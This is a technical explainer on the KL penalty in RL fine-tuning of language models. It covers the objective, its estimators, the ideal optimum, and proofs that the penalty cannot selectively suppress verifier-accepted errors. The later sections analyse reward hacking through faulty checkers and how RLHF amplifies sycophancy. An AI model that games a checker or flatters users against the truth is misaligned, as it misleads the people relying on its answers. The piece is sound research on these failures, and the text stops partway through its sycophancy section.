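# The KL penalty to a reference model in RL fine-tuning, and why it cannot single out harmful changes

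## What is the KL penalty, and what is it for?

The KL penalty is a term in the objective developers use to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model writes responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write responses that score well. The penalty lowers the score as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Developers introduced the penalty to keep text fluent and to stop models from exploiting an imperfect score. Its use for safety is limited because the KL divergence measures only how far the probabilities have moved, not whether the change was harmful or useful.

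### The objective

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. The reference model is a fixed model that the policy is compared with during training, usually the model the run started from. Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RL for language models, that the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier RL checkpoint.

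The reward is a number for each response, and it has two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a model of human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) asked people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, trained a reward model to predict the log odds of each choice, and then trained the policy to raise the reward model's score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics problems, using a program that extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known answer. Much RLVR work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL algorithm that samples several responses to one prompt and scores each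 against the others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

With the penalty included, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt and y a response, π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and r(x, y) is the reward. E stands for the average over training prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL coefficient β is a positive number that the developer chooses. For a single prompt,

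KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

where the average again runs over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves one nat further from the reference model must gain more than 0.1 in average reward for the move to pay. A penalty with one β for all prompts, tokens and behaviours is a uniform penalty.

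The penalty is asymmetric because it is averaged over the policy's own responses. It is large where the policy puts substantial probability on text that the reference model would rarely produce, but text that the policy has stopped producing contributes almost nothing.

### From whole responses to tokens

Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for two large language models, because the average covers every possible response. Training code estimates it from samples, one token at a time. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

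log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] = Σₜ log [ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

Lambert's code follows the formula directly. The policy generates a response, and both models process the same tokens. The program then sums the log-probabilities that each model gave to those tokens and subtracts one total from the other.

Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 prime?" and the policy generates three tokens: "No", a full stop, and an end-of-response marker. The probabilities below are invented.

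| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio (K1) | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| full stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.625 | −0.22 | 0.03 |
| whole response | 0.27 | 0.1125 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

The whole response is 2.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so its log-ratio is 0.88. If the reward is 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty reduces it to about 0.91. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the word "No", where training has changed the model's answer. The third token has a negative log-ratio because the policy is less likely than the reference model to stop there.

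A single sample can therefore be misleading. If "Yes" were the only alternative first word, the policy would give it a probability of 0.40 and the reference model 0.80, and a sampled "Yes" would contribute −0.69. The true divergence at the first position is the average weighted by the policy's probabilities, 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.4 × (−0.69) = 0.38. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that the plain estimate is unbiased (correct on average) but noisy, and that it can be negative, although the true divergence never is. They propose computing the divergence between the two next-token distributions exactly at each position, which would replace the sampled 1.10 or −0.69 with 0.38.

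Practitioners more often use the K3 estimator, shown in the last column. If ρ is the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's, the plain log-ratio, K1, is −log ρ, and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. The extra term, ρ − 1, averages to zero over tokens that the policy samples, so K3 has the same mean as K1. K3 also cannot go negative. It is known for being less noisy than K1, which is true when the two models are close, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can otherwise grow without bound. On tokens that the policy did not sample, K3 no longer estimates a KL divergence, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

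A good estimate of the divergence can still give poor training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the early RLHF papers, subtracts K1 from the reward, whereas GRPO adds K3 to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients, or parameter updates, that different choices produce. K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the objective above. K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero and does not depend on the reference model, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to that model. K3 in the loss approximates the correct gradient well when the policy is near the reference model, but is too weak when the policy makes a response much more likely than the reference model does. If the response is 100 times more likely, the pull back towards the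 reference model should be proportional to log 100, or about 4.6, but with K3 it is proportional to 0.99.

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training was stable with K1 in the reward, unstable with K1 in the loss, and collapsed with K3 in the reward. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, was stable despite its bias, but K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. The same β in two papers may therefore restrain the models by quite different amounts.

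### The ideal optimum

The objective has an exact solution if one imagines a policy free to take any shape. Take one prompt, and define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r/β = log π⋆ − log π₀ + log Z. Put this in place of the reward in the objective, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

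J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β · log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never positive and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used this formula, and *SAGE* (2026) gives it for RLVR.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives that, for a reward of 0 or 1, the log odds of success rise by exactly 1/β from their value under the reference model. The paper studies image generators, but the same algebra applies here. A prompt on which the reference model succeeds 10% of the time would reach 23% at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.04, a common setting in RLVR, the odds grow by a factor of e²⁵, about 72 billion. A correct answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts would then make up more than 99.99% of the policy's responses. A response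 that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

Real runs do not reach the formula's optimum. When Ziegler and colleagues compared a small trained policy with the computed optimum, a significant gap remained after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of it. How close a run gets depends partly on its length, its learning rate and which responses it happens to sample.

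Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's output to a variance of 1 to keep that scale consistent across training. GRPO commonly divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, which changes the effective ratio from prompt to prompt.

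DPO rearranges the same solution to express the reward as r = β · log(π⋆/π₀) + β · log Z. Because log Z is the same for any two responses to one prompt, it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO assumes that a person's chance of preferring one response depends on this difference in reward. It can then train the policy directly to give the preferred response a larger β · log(π/π₀) than the rejected one. DPO adds no explicit penalty, but its β and reference model have the same meaning as in the objective above.

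### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π⋆ has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the weight of new evidence to give an updated belief, the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π⋆ as the posterior. In this view, training amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to a posterior that can't be computed directly.

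Without the penalty, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it, since any probability on a lower-scoring response lowers the average reward. The penalty changes the target from one best response to a whole distribution. They add that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks, and either can fail without the other. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot never to curse could choose as the target the reference distribution with every cursing response removed and the rest kept in the same proportions.

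The algebra is correct, but the case for wanting this posterior is weaker. A system that must act or give one correct answer may not need variety, and a developer who wants variety could reward it directly. Korbak and colleagues grant that in translation or summarisation people may care only about the best output, but they reply that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty and that the single likeliest output is often poor. They also concede that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on choosing β. Calling exp(r/β) evidence also does not make the reward accurate, so if the reward model is wrong, a correct update will carry its errors into the posterior.

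### Origin and intended purposes

The KL penalty predates today's language models and comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought it to sequence models, using small recurrent networks that wrote melodies and molecular formulas. After learning from data, these networks still produced wandering tunes and many invalid molecules. The team added rewards for following rules of music theory and for desirable molecular properties, and kept a frozen copy of the original network as the prior. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing, and more of the molecules were valid. The team used the penalty because they distrusted the reward. Hand-written rules captured only part of what makes a good melody, so most of the knowledge had to keep coming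 from the data.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on human preferences. They fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. In their experiments on style, they raised β when the measured divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Adjusting β this way made runs comparable, since the same β could lead to quite different divergences from one random seed to the next.

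Most of the purposes people still claim for the penalty appear in these early papers. One is to keep the text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the output coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues add that the term works as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping several options open, which deters the policy from settling on a single kind of output. Both teams also wanted to keep the policy near the text used to train the reward model, because the model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text. Lambert lists what over-optimisation looks like when this fails: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers.

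The penalty's remaining purpose is to help the model keep its existing abilities. Shah and colleagues say it should reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training, among other problems. The link is less direct for this purpose, because training measures the divergence on its own prompts, and the skills at risk may involve quite different ones. According to Lambert, Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task's prompts closely predicted the loss of old skills across RL and supervised runs, with an R² of 0.96. However, they measured the divergence from the original model to the trained one, which is the opposite direction from the penalty. The correlation also doesn't establish whether adding a penalty to a given run would preserve the skills.

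### Use in 2026

Lambert writes that the KL penalty is the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF and that most implementations use it as of 2026, usually with a small fixed β instead of the 2019 controller.

RLVR practitioners differ on whether to use the penalty. One of its main purposes is to keep the policy close to the reward model's training examples, which no longer applies when an automatic check replaces the reward model. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from the same course, reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty, and that recent recipes for tool-using agents tend to limit drift from the model that generated the training samples instead. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to 0 on the grounds that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.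 Other RLVR work keeps a weak penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 on school mathematics problems, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value and treats β = 1 as a stress test.

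## Why does it charge the same for harmful and useful changes?

The KL divergence depends only on probabilities. If two behaviours start equally rare and become equally common, the minimum KL penalty is the same for both, even if one is a correct proof and the other a deception.

### The cost of changing how often a behaviour occurs

Take one prompt and any set S of responses, such as all correct proofs or all deceptive answers. Suppose the reference model gives a response from S with probability p, and the policy does so with probability q. The divergence then splits into three parts:

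KL(π ‖ π₀) = d(q ‖ p) + q · KL(inside S) + (1 − q) · KL(outside S)

d(q ‖ p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ]

The two-outcome term, d(q ‖ p), depends only on the probability of S before and after training. The other terms measure changes in the relative probabilities of responses within S and within the rest. They are never negative, and they are zero if training multiplies the probability of every response in S by one factor and that of every other response by another. So d(q ‖ p) is the smallest divergence that can move the probability of S from p to q.

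Raising a behaviour from 1% to 50% adds at least 0.5 · log 50 + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.04, the penalty lowers the objective by about 0.065. If the checker accepts only that behaviour, the change raises the average reward by 0.49, so training will strongly favour it. Both figures are the same whether the behaviour is a useful proof or a harmful deception.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this formula as a lower bound on the divergence needed to raise a model's rate of correct mathematical answers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the same formula to find the smallest change that would reverse a model's recommendation on a question of values. Moving a model from favouring one option 90% of the time to favouring it 50% of the time requires a divergence of at least 0.51 nats, the same minimum as raising its rate of correct answers from 10% to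 50%.

The penalty does depend on how rare the behaviour was in the reference model, and this can work against useful changes. Suppose the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts but gives a deceptive answer 10% of the time. Raising the proof to 50% adds at least 6.2 nats to the KL divergence, about twelve times the minimum for raising the deception to 50%. Cutting a response from 10% to 1% also adds at least 0.07 nats, whether the response is harmful or useful.

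In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a strong KL term as a "uniform penalty" that suppresses both degradation and useful exploration. They resumed training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from its best checkpoint, which also served as the reference model. Without a KL penalty, the model's validation score fell. A penalty with β = 1 prevented the fall but also stopped further improvement.

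### When correct responses and errors earn the same reward

An accepted error is a wrong response that the automatic checker accepts. Suppose the reference model's responses to some prompt are 10% correct, 10% accepted errors and 80% rejected. The checker gives correct responses and accepted errors a reward of 1, and rejected responses a reward of 0.

The theoretical optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 0.5, correct responses and accepted errors both grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, before rescaling. After rescaling, about 32% of responses are correct, 32% are accepted errors and 35% are rejected. At β = 0.1, rejected responses almost disappear and the other two groups make up about 50% each. A developer would see the reward rise from 0.2 to nearly 1, but errors would still make up half of the responses the checker accepts.

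No choice of β changes that ratio. For any two responses a and b, the rescaling factor cancels, leaving

log[ π⋆(a)/π⋆(b) ] = log[ π₀(a)/π₀(b) ] + [ r(a) − r(b) ]/β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to show that, at every β, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. The paper focuses on diversity, because a rare correct answer never becomes more likely relative to a common one. The same algebra applies when the common answer is wrong but receives the same reward.

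Reward alone does not determine the ratio of correct responses to accepted errors, meaning wrong responses that pass the check. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that always passes the check has the same average reward, whether its responses are all correct or all accepted errors. With a small KL penalty, these policies no longer all score equally. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimum approaches the reference model restricted to accepted responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This is an advantage if the reference model already favours correct responses. If it gave 18% correct responses and 2% accepted errors, the ideal optimum would keep the ratio at nine to one.

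A real network may be unable to represent the ideal optimum, and then the proportions among accepted responses can change. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of which the checker accepts. One policy nearly preserves the reference proportions and passes 93% of the time, while another puts 88% of its probability on a single accepted response and passes 98% of the time. With his numbers, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. Each policy's score is the same whether the favoured response is correct or wrong. Moving from the first policy to the second would raise errors from 36% to 90% of accepted responses if the favoured response were the only accepted error, and would lower them from 64% to 10% if it were the only correct one.

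How often a checker accepts wrong answers depends heavily on the checker. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based mathematics checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but on one mathematics benchmark, a language model acting as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong responses. Unit tests for code also pass some wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined GRPO groups in which at least one program passed the tests. In 11.9% to 13.9% of these groups, depending on the model family, a stricter test suite rejected every passing program, so all the reinforcement went to false positives. Gupta and Joshi add that, on inspection, only about half of such false positives were really wrong, so the share of groups that reinforced only faulty code is probably smaller.

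The proportion of errors also depends on how hard the prompt is. *Mining or Synthesis?* calculates it from the model's rate of correct answers, α, and the checker's chance of accepting a wrong one, ε:

share of errors among accepted responses = (1 − α)ε / [ α + (1 − α)ε ]

The example above has α = 10% and ε = 1/9. With the same checker, errors make up 10% of accepted responses on a prompt the model solves half the time, but 92% on a prompt it solves 1% of the time. The formula assumes that ε is the same for every prompt, which is not true of real checkers. It still shows why preserving the reference ratio protects least on hard problems, where developers most want the model to improve.

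### When errors earn more

A checker can also score errors above correct responses. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. If such rejections were random, a correct answer would score about half a point on average, while an error that always passes would score a full point. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared several degraded checkers with an exact one before any training. One that checked only the final decision did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones (selection error 0.504). Another reversed the correct choice in 20.8% of selections.

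If the reference model stays the same but accepted errors earn a reward of 1.5, then at the ideal optimum they grow by a factor of exp(0.5/β) relative to correct responses. Limiting that factor to 2 requires β = 0.5/log 2, or about 0.72. But this β also limits the growth of correct responses relative to rejected ones to exp(1/β) = 4. The optimum is then 20% correct responses, 40% accepted errors and 40% rejected responses.

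The table compares the two reward schemes, in rounded percentages.

| β | Errors earn 1: correct / errors / rejected | Errors earn 1.5: correct / errors / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 20 / 60 | 18 / 29 / 53 |
| 0.72 | 25 / 25 / 50 | 20 / 40 / 40 |
| 0.5 | 32 / 32 / 35 | 21 / 57 / 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 |

A stricter limit on errors allows very little learning. Keeping the ratio of errors to correct responses from growing by more than 10% requires a β of about 5.2, and at that β the share of correct responses rises only from 10% to 11.5%. Lowering β increases that share at first, because correct responses gain probability from rejected ones, but below about 0.54 they lose more to errors than they gain. The share of correct responses never exceeds 21% at any β.

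The values of β in common use are far below that point. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They describe β as setting the trade-off between high reward and high probability under the reference model. Suppose a correct response is a thousand times less likely than an error under the reference model, but its reward is 0.1 higher. It becomes more likely than the error only if β is below 0.1/log 1000, or about 0.014. So a penalty strong enough to suppress a high-reward error can also keep a rare correct response from becoming more likely than a common error.

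### What the training record can reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even rules that adjust training according to what happens during the run cannot guarantee selective control if they rely only on the training record. Selective control means lowering the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct responses. The record includes every prompt, sampled response and checker verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything one can calculate from these. The checker's verdicts are its only information about correctness.

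The proof compares different ways of labeling the same responses correct or wrong. Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a correct response. Every labeling consistent with the checker therefore marks rejected responses wrong, but labelings can differ on accepted ones. Suppose the task is to write a function that averages a list of numbers, and no test uses an empty list. Some programs return zero for an empty list and others raise an error. Both kinds pass the tests, and which kind is correct depends on what the developer intended.

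Three propositions follow from the fact that the true assignment has no effect on training.

Proposition 4.1 is about detecting errors. The training record has the same probability distribution under an assignment that makes every accepted response correct as under one that makes some of them wrong. An alarm based on the record will therefore go off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

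Proposition 4.2 shows that even someone who knows that accepted errors exist cannot tell from the record which responses they are. For any method of labelling responses and any accepted response, some assignment consistent with the checker makes the method wrong about that response with probability at least one half.

Proposition 4.3 also rules out a guarantee that training can reduce errors selectively without finding each one. Selective control means that whenever errors have positive probability, the probability of accepted errors falls and the probability of correct responses does not. No correction to the training updates that depends only on the record can guarantee this under every assignment that fits the checker.

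The proof works by swapping the labels:

1. Choose an assignment under which the starting policy gives both correct responses and accepted errors. Let A be the set of correct responses and B the set of accepted errors.
2. Make a second assignment by swapping the labels of A and B and leaving rejected responses labelled wrong. In symbols, if R is the checker's verdict and c₁ the original assignment, the new one is c₂ = R − c₁. It fits the checker equally well.
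3. Imagine two training runs, one under each assignment, with the same starting policy, training procedure and random draws. Both runs sample the same first response, and the checker returns the same verdict. The correction depends only on the record, so it is the same in both runs, and so is the update. The argument repeats at every later step, so the two runs produce identical policies throughout.
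4. Under the original assignment, selective control requires the probability of B to fall and that of A not to fall. Under the swapped assignment, it requires the probability of A to fall and that of B not to fall. Because the two runs have the same policy, each probability would have to both fall and not fall at the same moment, which is impossible.

The contradiction appears as soon as training begins, so a longer record does not remove it. Randomising the correction does not help either, because the argument applies separately to each set of random draws.

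### Applying the result to the KL penalty

Moya and colleagues then ask what a KL penalty can guarantee. Let K be the policy's divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts, and let P be the probability that the checker accepts a response. The objective is P − βK. Under exact gradient ascent it never decreases, so a run that starts at the reference model satisfies

K ≤ (P − P₀)/β ≤ (1 − P₀)/β

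where P₀ is the starting acceptance rate. The penalty therefore does limit how far the policy moves. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on behaviour: the probability of any fixed set of responses can change by at most √(K/2).

In the three-class example with equal rewards and β = 0.5, the divergence at the ideal optimum is 0.47 nats. Pinsker's inequality therefore limits the change in the probability of accepted errors to at most 49 percentage points, and the actual increase is 22. The same limit applies to the probability of correct responses, and it does not determine whether either probability rises or falls.

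Proposition 4.3 covers the KL penalty because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference model. Swapping the labels of correct responses and accepted errors changes neither the penalty nor its gradient. The two runs in the proof therefore stay identical, and the penalty cannot guarantee selective control under both assignments. Tuning β does not avoid the problem. Even the early controllers that adjusted β to reach a target divergence used only information in the record.

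Moya and colleagues illustrate Proposition 4.3 with a different penalty, one on the squared size of the reward's gradient. They used a small simulated task with eight prompts, in which correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses each started with one third of the probability. They then evaluated the same training runs under two opposite assignments. With no penalty, training was selective at every recorded time under the first assignment and never under the second. With a penalty weight of 4, it was selective under neither. With a weight of 16, it was never selective under the first and was selective less than a quarter of the time under the second. Changing the weight changed which assignment benefited, but no update was selective under both. Their language-model runs used a KL coefficient of 0, so only the proof supports the conclusion about KL.

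### When returning to the reference model does harm

A penalty can also undo an improvement. Moya and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, one correct and one wrong, both of which the checker accepts. The reward is always 1, so it doesn't push the policy towards either response. Suppose the reference model gives each response half the time, while the current policy gives the correct one 90% of the time. A penalty for departing from the reference ratio will push the correct response's probability back towards 50%, making the wrong response more likely.

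They work this out for a penalty on the squared difference between the two models' log-ratios. The KL penalty acts in the same direction. If the policy gives the correct response with probability s, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to s is

log[ s/(1 − s) ] − log[ s₀/(1 − s₀) ]

where s₀ is the reference model's probability of the correct response. The derivative is positive whenever the policy is more accurate than the reference model, so reducing the divergence means reducing accuracy. The example needs a policy that is already better than its reference model, perhaps because of an earlier stage of training. A policy that starts at the reference model would simply stay there, which preserves the existing errors.

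### What the result leaves open

The impossibility result rules out a guarantee that holds under every assignment consistent with the checker. It does not show that a KL penalty fails on any particular task. If A is correct and the penalty happens to favour A, errors will fall. Even if the checker could reject some correct responses, there would be no guarantee, because the swapped assignments would still be possible.

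One objection is that many of these assignments are absurd. For example, an assignment might call a program correct when it only lists the expected test outputs, though anyone who reads the program can tell that it does not solve the task. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of what a task requires can exclude such assignments, and that their proof no longer applies if it excludes one of the pair being swapped. Such knowledge has to come from outside the record, for example from stricter tests, a person who reads the code, or the audits of correctness they propose. Even then, someone would have to show that the resulting updates lower errors and preserve correct responses.

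The reference model can be another source of this knowledge. If developers have good reason to believe that it rarely produces accepted errors, and the divergence stays small, they can use Pinsker's inequality to conclude that the fine-tuned model also rarely produces them. This is weaker than selective control, since errors can still increase within the bound. It also depends on evidence about the reference model that the penalty cannot supply.

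*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the total probability of bad responses changes during training with a noisy checker. Without a KL term, that probability goes to zero if the checker is better than chance and to one if it is worse. With a KL term, it settles at a single value in between, which approaches the reference model's rate of bad responses as β grows. The penalty therefore prevents training from making every response bad when the checker is worse than chance, but it also prevents training from eliminating bad responses when the checker is better than chance.

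## What decides which behaviours grow?

Under a uniform KL penalty, the reward and the reference model's existing tendencies determine whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. The coefficient β mainly affects the size of the change. A behaviour grows when responses that show it tend to get higher rewards than the reference model's other responses to the same prompt, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

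The best-studied example is sycophancy, endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which RLHF increases it. The formulas below are written in terms of the KL coefficient, which is the inverse of the paper's β.

### The covariance rule

Let g(x, y) be any measure of a behaviour, such as 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For one prompt, Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the average of g between the reference model and the ideal optimum:

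E⋆[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

E⋆ is the average over responses from the ideal optimum, E₀ is the average over responses from the reference model, and Z is the rescaling factor. Cov₀ is the covariance over the reference model's responses, which is positive when responses with a high g also tend to have a high exp(r/β). The formula holds because the ideal optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so E⋆[g] equals E₀[g · exp(r/β)]/Z. Since Z equals E₀[exp(r/β)], subtracting E₀[g] leaves the covariance divided by Z.

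If the behaviour is either present or absent, and the reference model shows it with probability p, the formula becomes

change in probability = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average over the rest. The behaviour grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if it is smaller.

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is roughly Cov₀(g, r)/β. By Theorem 2, if the covariance between g and the reward is positive on average over prompts, the behaviour becomes more common at every β above some threshold. For a single prompt, the covariance is positive exactly when responses with the behaviour have a higher average reward than responses without it.

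Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are sycophantic and the rest are corrections, and that all responses of the same kind earn the same reward. The table gives the sycophancy rate at the ideal optimum.

| β | Corrections earn 0.5 more | Equal rewards | Sycophantic responses earn 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| 1 | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 40% |
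| 0.1 | 0.2% | 20% | 97% |

If sycophancy gets more reward than corrections, doubling β from 1 to 2 makes sycophancy grow by 4 percentage points instead of 9. If corrections get more reward, the same doubling leaves sycophancy at 16% instead of 13%, so the stronger penalty preserves some sycophancy that the reward would have removed.

The factor p(1 − p) depends on how often the reference model already shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues point out that it is close to zero when the reference model gives the correct answer very high probability whatever the user believes, which nearly eliminates the amplification. This protection weakens as β falls. With a reward gap of 0.5, a reference rate of 1% rises to only 1.6% at β = 1, but to 60% at β = 0.1.

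### When a few high rewards dominate

Changing β can reverse the direction of the effect only if rewards vary within a group. At small β, exp(r/β) grows so steeply with r that a few very high rewards can dominate m₁ or m₀. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reversal is possible with a counterexample in which the effect changes sign as optimisation becomes stronger.

Suppose corrections always earn a reward of 1, while sycophantic responses earn 0 except for one in a hundred that earns 5. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.05 for sycophancy. At β = 5, sycophancy falls from 20% to 17%, as the averages suggest. At β = 0.5, it rises to 88%, and nearly all of it consists of the rare responses that earned 5. The stronger penalty, β = 5, therefore prevents the increase. But if the rewards were swapped, the stronger penalty would do harm, because sycophancy would rise to 23% at β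 = 5 and fall below 1% at β = 0.5. Choosing β well would therefore require knowing which kind of response has the extreme rewards.

### How agreement comes to earn more

In RLHF, the reward gap can come from the people who compare responses. The usual reward model uses the difference between two responses' rewards to predict the log odds that a labeller will choose one over the other, so the gap between sycophantic and corrective responses depends on how labellers choose between the two kinds.

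Shapira and colleagues measure labellers' bias as the average log odds in favour of the agreeing response in such comparisons. Their Theorem 4 shows that, in an idealised case with unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the preferences exactly, agreement earns a higher average reward if and only if this bias is positive. The proof shows that the reward gap equals the bias. Labellers would need to choose the agreeing response in only 62% of comparisons to produce the gap of 0.5 in the table.

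A behaviour can win the majority vote and still have negative average log odds. Suppose four in five agreeing responses each win 70% of their comparisons with corrections, and the rest each win 1%. Agreeing responses then win 56% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are −0.24, so training with a strong penalty would make agreement less common.

Theorem 5 extends the result to a reward model that fits imperfectly. If every preference probability, true or predicted, lies between 10% and 90%, and the model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, a bias above 0.22 still guarantees a positive gap.

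Labellers may prefer a false answer because they find it more supportive or less embarrassing for the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that shared mistakes make sycophancy worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the responses. The preference itself is better supported. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and trusted sycophantic models more.

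Labellers' preferences may not fully explain sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also change their answers to match claims from sources other than the user, especially sources that seem reliable. When the user and another source backed different wrong answers, the models agreed with the other source more often. We would not expect that from a learned wish for the user's approval. The paper argues instead that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt in general. If so, biased rewards would strengthen a habit that also has other causes.

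### How often rewards favour agreement

To measure reward gaps in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, mostly from the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA benchmarks, and added pressure from a user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. In others, the user doubts the model's answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B.

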